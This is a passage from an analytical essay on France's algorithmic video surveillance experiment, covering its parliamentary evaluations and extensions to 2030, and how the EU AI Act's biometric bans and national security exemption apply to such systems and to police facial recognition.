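In February 2025, a review by the Senate's law committee, led by senators Françoise Dumont and Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie, used much the same evidence and agreed that the results justified neither making the system permanent nor abandoning it. But the Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025) went further and recommended an extension, because the users all wanted one and the evaluators had found no harm to civil liberties. It also proposed longer deployments outside major events, in clearly defined areas with serious security risks, and more freedom for users to choose their suppliers. In return, the committee wanted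 better training, clearer public information and a legal guarantee of the evaluation committee's independence. It also wanted to keep the bans on biometrics and facial recognition.

The Senate also reported that the police prefecture published its order for the start of the Olympics five days after the software went live. The prefecture blamed an internal malfunction. The Defender of Rights, France's ombudsman, had suggested publishing orders 48 hours in advance so that people could challenge them in time.

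*Bilan des jeux olympiques et paralympiques dans le domaine de la sécurité* (Martineau and Peu, 2025), the report of a short Assembly mission, examined the security of the Games as a whole. Its scope was wider than the VSA experiment, and a successful Games could easily have been mistaken for a successful experiment. According to *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* (Dumortier, 2026), the parliamentary reports and the Vigouroux committee all concluded that VSA had made no significant contribution, and deputies and senators credited the success to something else. Opponents of an extension used these findings, including the deputy Abdelkader Lahmar, whose written question to the interior minister, *Prolonger l'expérimentation de la VSA est inefficace et liberticide !*, cited both the mission and the committee's mixed results.

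Supporters of an extension answered that the trial had been too short. The Senate's rapporteurs pointed out that most events lasted two or three days, which left little time to adjust the cameras. The government's delegate for the Games wanted several more years for the technology to mature. The delegate also mentioned the 2030 Winter Games, where the police would have to control access to large unfenced areas in the mountains.

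Some evidence supports this. Two thirds of the SNCF's alerts were false while it was setting up the system, but about 43% of its intrusion and object alerts were false in operation. In Cannes, staff who had been discouraged in May were fairly satisfied by December, and the software now spotted soldiers' rifles. However, the Comité d'évaluation attributed the progress to better camera positions, better settings and more practised staff, since the software did not learn from use. Cannes had also raised the threshold for alerts, which reduces false alarms but can hide real events. More time with the same product would probably not have fixed the fire and fall detectors.

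Lack of time was only part of the problem. The software had added little because large events are already heavily policed, and a longer trial at such events would have had the same problem. The argument for more time therefore became an argument for using VSA in more places. The senators did not say what result would be bad enough to end the experiment, and without such a limit almost any result could justify another extension.

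### The failed extension and the 2030 Games law

Parliament first tried to extend the experiment through an amendment to a bill on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down the amendment as a legislative rider, a provision with no direct or indirect link to the bill containing it (decision 2025-878 DC). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the same extension would be constitutional in a suitable bill. The permission had already expired on 31 March and was not renewed for almost a year.

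The government tried again in Article 35 of its bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. In the Assemblée nationale, deputies from La France insoumise proposed an amendment to turn the article into a ban on algorithmic processing of surveillance images "in all places", which was essentially La Quadrature's position. The Greens proposed a compromise that would allow the software to run only from 1 September 2029 to 1 March 2030, around the Games. According to another opposition amendment, the government's supporters said in committee that the executive also meant to add to the list of detectable events by decree.

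The law of 20 March 2026 instead revived the experiment immediately and extended it to 31 December 2027. Although the law was about the 2030 Games, the surveillance it authorised was due to end more than two years before they opened. Parliament could have covered the Games without the years before them, as the Greens' amendment shows, though the earlier period can be defended as time for preparation. The dates alone give good support to La Quadrature's claim that the Games were a pretext.

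### RIPOST

The 2027 end date was replaced in less than five months. Nuñez, the former police prefect, was now interior minister, and his public order bill, known as RIPOST, contained another extension. The Assembly deleted the article, but the government restored it with amendment 907, and it became Article 50 of the law Parliament adopted in July 2026. On 14 August the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law but struck down several provisions, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The Council left Article 50 in place (decision 2026-915 DC).

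Article 50 extends the experiment to 31 December 2030. Besides events, the software may now cover the surroundings of buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. This exposure can result from exceptional circumstances or be permanent because of the nature of the place. An authorisation can last three months, up from one month under the 2023 law, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists.

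A permanently exposed place will nearly always meet the condition for renewal. La Quadrature du Net concludes that surveillance there could become almost permanent, which seems a fair reading, at least until the end of 2030. The prefect must end an authorisation once its conditions disappear, but this duty would rarely apply to a railway station, if the minister lists one, because a station stays exposed.

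The interior ministry decides by order which places qualify. When La Quadrature reviewed the law on 9 September 2026, the list was still unknown, and the association warned that it could affect every town in France. It had some reason to expect a broad reading, because the authorities had already found the required level of risk at Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain matches. A short list of obvious targets would keep Article 50 close to what the Senate recommended in 2025, but a long list would make algorithmic video surveillance an ordinary tool of policing.

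### Testing the "small steps" argument

La Quadrature calls this history a "strategy of small steps" in which the state introduces VSA gradually, each time as an experiment, so that people get used to it and never have a real debate about whether to accept it.

The dates and places fit this description well. The experiment began as a measure for events around the Paris Games and now covers permanent sites until 2030. Some politicians were also pressing for more before they had any results. The Senate adopted a bill on biometric recognition in public space on 12 June 2023, less than a month after the Olympics law. In May 2024, Renaissance Numérique (2024), a think tank on digital policy, objected to plans to extend the experiment before anyone had evaluated it. Among the users, RATP staff told the Vigouroux committee that they would like to detect fights and street vendors, and SNCF operators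 wanted to search for people automatically in real time.

The word "strategy" is harder to justify, since it implies that somebody planned the sequence. The Constitutional Council stopped one extension, the experiment lapsed for a year, and the Assembly voted at one point to remove the article from RIPOST. Parliament also dropped the attempt to add shops. Article 50, as La Quadrature itself describes it, changes where and for how long the software may run, but does not lift the ban on facial recognition. A government without a plan could have produced much the same history if it wanted to keep its options open while police and transport companies asked for more.

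The extensions still left room for some debate, as opponents tabled bans on VSA and deputies discussed them. But the government and its allies always attached VSA to a larger bill on the Games, transport or public order. In RIPOST, the harsher penalties for unauthorised raves drew much of the attention. Parliament has never voted on a bill solely about VSA in public space.

The Senate's rapporteurs would explain the same sequence as an honest trial that needed more time and better conditions. That explanation fits the extension to 2027 reasonably well, but it fits RIPOST less well. Parliament adopted RIPOST four months after the experiment restarted, too early to have learned much from the second round. In September, La Quadrature was still asking whether the government would reappoint the evaluation committee. The Constitutional Council requires an evaluation before the system becomes permanent,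 but this condition does not apply as long as Parliament calls the system an experiment.

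## The biometric ban and the national security exemption in the EU AI Act

La Quadrature never persuaded the French Parliament to ban VSA. An EU regulation could have banned it in France without Parliament's support, because EU regulations override national law. The obvious place for such a ban was the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the member states gave final approval on 21 May 2024.

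The decisive bargaining took place between June and December 2023 in closed negotiations called trilogues, where the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agree on a text with the Commission's help. The Council represents the national governments, and its initial position on police surveillance was very different from Parliament's.

### What Parliament and the governments wanted

Much of the dispute concerned remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces, gait or other bodily traits with a database. Police can do this live ("real-time") or on recordings ("post"). The Commission's draft banned live use by the police but with broad exceptions. Parliament adopted a stricter position on 14 June 2023, with 499 votes in favour. According to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023),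 published by a network of European digital rights groups, Parliament wanted to ban:

- all live biometric identification in public spaces;
- identification on recordings, except by police with a judge's authorisation;
- software that sorts people by sensitive characteristics such as skin colour or gender, even if it identifies nobody;
- emotion recognition by police, border authorities, employers and schools;
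- the mass collection of images to build facial recognition databases.

Some members also proposed banning automated surveillance of behaviour, which France had just authorised for the Olympics. The proposal failed by 277 votes to 306, with 38 abstentions, according to *Historic vote* (2023), a press release by Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member of the Parliament. This vote mattered most for VSA because Parliament entered the trilogues without a ban on behaviour detection, so La Quadrature was unlikely to get one even if the governments accepted all of Parliament's demands.

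The governments had moved in the opposite direction. Their joint position exempted AI for military, defence and national security purposes. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* dates the position to 18 November 2022. EDRi complained that it also widened the Commission's exceptions for live identification and weakened the safeguards. Austria and Germany openly disagreed with this.

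### The letters La Quadrature signed

Coalitions of associations sent the negotiators several open letters, and La Quadrature signed only some of them. Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* (July 2023) has the most complete list of demands. Its signatories wanted a ban on live and retrospective identification in public by anyone, without exception. They also wanted bans on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and behaviour detection in public spaces, and no blanket exemption for national security. La Quadrature is not listed as a signatory. It also did not sign Access Now's *Council of the E.U. risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) or Amnesty International's *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, a September 2023 letter against the national security exemption.

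La Quadrature du Net and more than 170 other associations signed an international letter calling for an outright ban on facial recognition and other remote biometric recognition that enables mass surveillance or discriminatory targeting. The letter, as La Quadrature du Net reproduced it, rules out any technical or legal safeguard as a solution. In France, the association also demanded a ban on algorithmic video surveillance, which covered behaviour detection. Together, these positions went about as far as the July statement.

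La Quadrature also signed a letter that the coalition sent on 8 December 2023, during the last trilogue. ARTICLE 19's *EU: AI Act negotiators must not trade away our rights* lists it among 60 signatory organisations. The total later rose to 70 organisations and 34 experts, according to Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023). The signatories accused governments of trying to legalise mass biometric surveillance and discriminatory police software, and objected to "blanket national security exemptions". They defended Parliament's bans. Parliament had already accepted that police could search recordings with a judge's permission, but by then any alternative to its compromise would have been weaker.

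### Live identification and searches of recordings

The final Act bans live remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible spaces, unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- to search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
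- to find or identify a suspect in one of 16 listed types of crime, if the European Union's *Article 5 prohibited AI practices* threshold is met: a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Before using live facial recognition, the police must assess its effect on fundamental rights and get authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, according to the European Parliament's summary of the Act. They may use it only for a limited time and in a limited area, and cannot take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone solely because of a match. A member state that wants to use the exceptions must also provide for them in its own law, so the Act does not by itself permit live facial recognition on French streets.

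La Quadrature had wanted no exceptions. Before the trilogues began, Breyer gave the best reason for that position, which was that the cameras have to scan everyone to find one wanted person, and the police are always looking for someone. The conditions limit whom the police may search for, but do much less to limit whose faces the software examines.

Some governments wanted even wider exceptions. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents that the journalism consortium Investigate Europe obtained from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. In late November 2023, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pushed to lengthen the list of crimes. Several states wanted to add dozens more but did not succeed.

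The Act classes retrospective identification systems as high-risk rather than banning them, so they must meet requirements on documentation, data quality and human oversight. Police searching recordings for a particular suspect will need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours. The exception is a first identification of a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to the crime, which is probably the most common reason to run a face through a database.

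La Quadrature du Net's *With the AI Act adopted, the techno-solutionist gold-rush can continue* (2024) objects that any system can escape the ban if the police do not use it in real time. The Act partly addresses this by treating short delays as real time, so the police could not avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but they could by waiting until a demonstration is over.

### Categorisation and emotion recognition

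Parliament's ban on sorting people by sensitive characteristics survived in a narrower form. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) forbids systems that use people's biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. But it does not cover filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

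La Quadrature concludes that the police may use AI to infer any of the characteristics on the list. The wording allows that reading, but the Act's preamble suggests a narrower one, with the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. It would be strange to ban inferring someone's religion from their face and then, in half a sentence, exempt the police, who are the most worrying users. Still, the drafting is poor enough that a police force could argue for the broader reading.

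In a document of 24 November 2023, the French government asked for police to be allowed to search for people displaying a religious belief or political opinion, for instance by wearing a badge, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. Maggiore and colleagues link this request to the exemption. The badge is an odd example because it is not a bodily trait, and software that looked only for badges might never have fallen under a ban on biometric categorisation.

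The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, but not its use by police or border authorities, which Parliament had also wanted to ban. Police systems are instead classed as high-risk. At a meeting on 29 November 2023, Denmark's ambassador wanted any ban limited to cases with a risk of discrimination, and the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took similar positions. The result was a clear defeat for La Quadrature, which had just signed a letter calling the technology discredited.

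### The national security exemption

The Commission's 2021 draft exempted only military AI. Article 2(3) of the final text also excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company carries out the activity. The Act's rules, including the bans in Article 5, do not apply to such systems.

On 18 November 2022, France's representative told the other EU ambassadors that the Act's exclusion of security and defence had to be maintained "at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed the French position at a later meeting. A source on Parliament's side told Maggiore and colleagues that this was one of the toughest battles of the negotiations and that Parliament lost it.

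In May 2024, eight months before these documents came out, La Quadrature blamed France for the weakness of the Act. The minutes largely support this, since they show France pressing on most of the biometric provisions. They are weaker evidence that France decided the result, because the exemption was already in the governments' joint position, at least eight other states supported it, and the recorded objections on emotion recognition did not come from France.

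The governments had a serious legal argument, because the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and Article 2(3) of the AI Act refers to that division of powers. A committee of the French Senate also warned that the draft would cause operational difficulties for the security forces. It wanted to exclude defence and national security and to adjust the rules for the police, with safeguards for fundamental rights. Speaking at the Assemblée nationale on 15 November 2023, a supporter of the military exclusion argued that the security services needed some room to use AI, including live facial recognition, but under judicial control.

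The need to fight terrorism does not quite justify the whole exemption, because Article 5 already lets police use live identification against a terrorist threat, with prior authorisation. The exemption in Article 2(3) removes the requirements for authorisation, an impact assessment and outside supervision. A narrower exemption from publication would address an intelligence service's possible objection that registering its tools would warn its targets. Amnesty International's letter instead proposed judging exceptions case by case. It pointed to Pegasus, spyware that some EU states had used against journalists and opposition politicians.

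### La Quadrature's 2020 case and the limits of the exemption

La Quadrature had already gone to court over the meaning of national security. In October 2020 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a challenge by La Quadrature and other associations to French data retention rules. The rules required telecoms and internet companies to keep records of all their customers' communications, such as who had contacted whom, when and from where. Governments argued that such rules protected national security and so lay outside EU law.

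The Court disagreed. It held that a national security measure escapes EU law only if the state acts without involving private parties, as *The AI Act National Security Exception* explains (Vogiatzoglou, 2024). If the state imposes duties on companies in a field that EU law covers, EU law applies and the Court can review the measure.

The Court also defined national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. The threat must be serious and either present or foreseeable. A general and permanent risk of unrest or serious crime is a matter of public security, to which the same exclusion does not apply. In practice, governments still had wide discretion. The Court allowed general data retention for limited periods during a serious threat, and in April 2021 the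 Conseil d'État found that France faced such a threat and left most of the French retention system in place.

Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher who also signed the December 2023 letter, argues that Article 2(3) contradicts the 2020 judgment by covering private companies. The Court's case law on the treaties ranks above the Act, so a future ruling could narrow the exemption. That may be difficult, because in 2020 the Court was stopping states from escaping data protection rules that already bound the telecoms companies. The EU's legislators have more freedom to decide what a new law covers, and they seem to have chosen the wording about private entities deliberately.

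Her other arguments do not require the Court to overturn anything. The exemption applies only when the purpose is exclusively national security, so a system that the police also use for ordinary crime must comply with the Act. Suppliers might need two versions of a product, which could make the exemption commercially unattractive. EU data protection law still applies where the data come from companies or the police, with the limits that the 2020 judgment set.

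Lawyers disagree about how reassuring this is. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that an exception in the AI Act does not make a practice legal, because constitutions and other laws still protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical aspects of AI in Brussels, answered that oversight mostly comes after the violation, and that the people affected often cannot complain. The Court has not yet settled what Article 2(3) covers. Until it does, the Commission and the national authorities have to enforce the distinction between national and public security, and each government has an interest in defining national security broadly.

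### Does the Act restrict software that flags a crowd movement?

A program used in the Olympics experiment might analyse video of the square outside a stadium and alert an operator when many people suddenly start running. It would not store descriptions of anyone or compare anyone with a database.

The AI Act's ban on live biometric identification does not apply to the program, which identifies nobody, although La Quadrature du Net wrote that the ban seemed to cover many uses of algorithmic video surveillance. The ban on biometric categorisation does not apply either, because the program does not infer anyone's race, religion or opinions. If the supplier claimed that the program detects panic or aggression, it might count as emotion recognition, but the Act allows the police to use that.

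La Quadrature's argument that VSA processes biometric data is somewhat easier to make under the AI Act than under data protection law, because the Act's definition does not expressly require that the data allow unique identification. This makes little difference to whether the Act bans VSA, because the bans depend on what a system does with the data, and detecting that a crowd is running is not a prohibited use.

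La Quadrature thought that police VSA would at most fall into the remaining category, high-risk, but a simple crowd detector does not clearly match any of the listed uses. Even if it did, Article 6(3) lets a supplier decide that its system is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. A supplier could say that its alert only prepares an operator's decision. In a document that Maggiore and colleagues obtained, Parliament's legal service criticised the "high level of subjectivity" that this leaves to companies.

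So the AI Act hardly restricts the program, and France does not need the national security exemption to run it. France would have trouble claiming the exemption anyway, because transport staff use the software alongside the police, and a dangerous crowd is usually a matter of public safety. The 2026 extension to permanently exposed places fits the exemption no better, because the Court of Justice treats a general and permanent risk as a matter of public security. French law does limit the crowd detector, by confining it to the experiment. The amendment rejected in June 2023 was the EU's best chance to restrict the program further.

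The Act treats software that searches recordings for a particular face as high-risk, and the French police use it heavily.

### Facial recognition and the protests of 2026

The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published guidelines on them two days later, but these are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes on its page *Prohibited practices*. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them days before the deadline. Duties for the category that includes retrospective identification will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amending law did not roll back anything already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

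The delay matters in France because of a police file called the TAJ (*traitement des antécédents judiciaires*), which holds records of people involved in criminal investigations. Since 2012, police and gendarmes have been able to compare its photographs with images from street cameras or social media. La Quadrature du Net's joint letter *Lettre commune : Interdisez la reconnaissance faciale sécuritaire* (2019) described this practice and asked France to ban all security uses of facial recognition. In April 2022, the Conseil d'État rejected La Quadrature's challenge to this use of the file.

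The file can include people who passed through a police station but were never prosecuted. La Quadrature du Net's *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026) cites Disclose's figure of up to a million facial recognition searches in 2024 and describes the legal basis as very doubtful.

In autumn 2026, a protest movement that had begun among high school students merged with one against the cost of living. Students blockaded their schools, and large demonstrations took place on 17 October. The police had images from street cameras, shops and drones, as well as thousands of videos that protesters had posted. Gérald Darmanin, by then justice minister, announced that the authorities would use facial recognition to identify participants.

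The ban on live identification does not apply if the police run these images through the TAJ after the event. The Act's authorisation rule for searches of recordings will not apply before December 2027, and even then it will exempt many first identifications of suspects. For now, the limits come from French law and the strict necessity test in the EU rules on police data. Comparing live drone footage with the TAJ would instead fall under the Article 5 ban and its conditions.

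La Quadrature du Net responded on 2 November by republishing part of a brochure it had issued in March. The group makes a historical and political case for prohibition, tracing facial recognition back to the body measurements that Alphonse Bertillon introduced at the Paris police prefecture in 1883, the identity booklets that France imposed on travelling people from 1912, and the identity card that the Vichy government extended to all citizens. It argues that facial recognition turns the face into a kind of barcode and subjects people to a permanent identity check that they cannot see.
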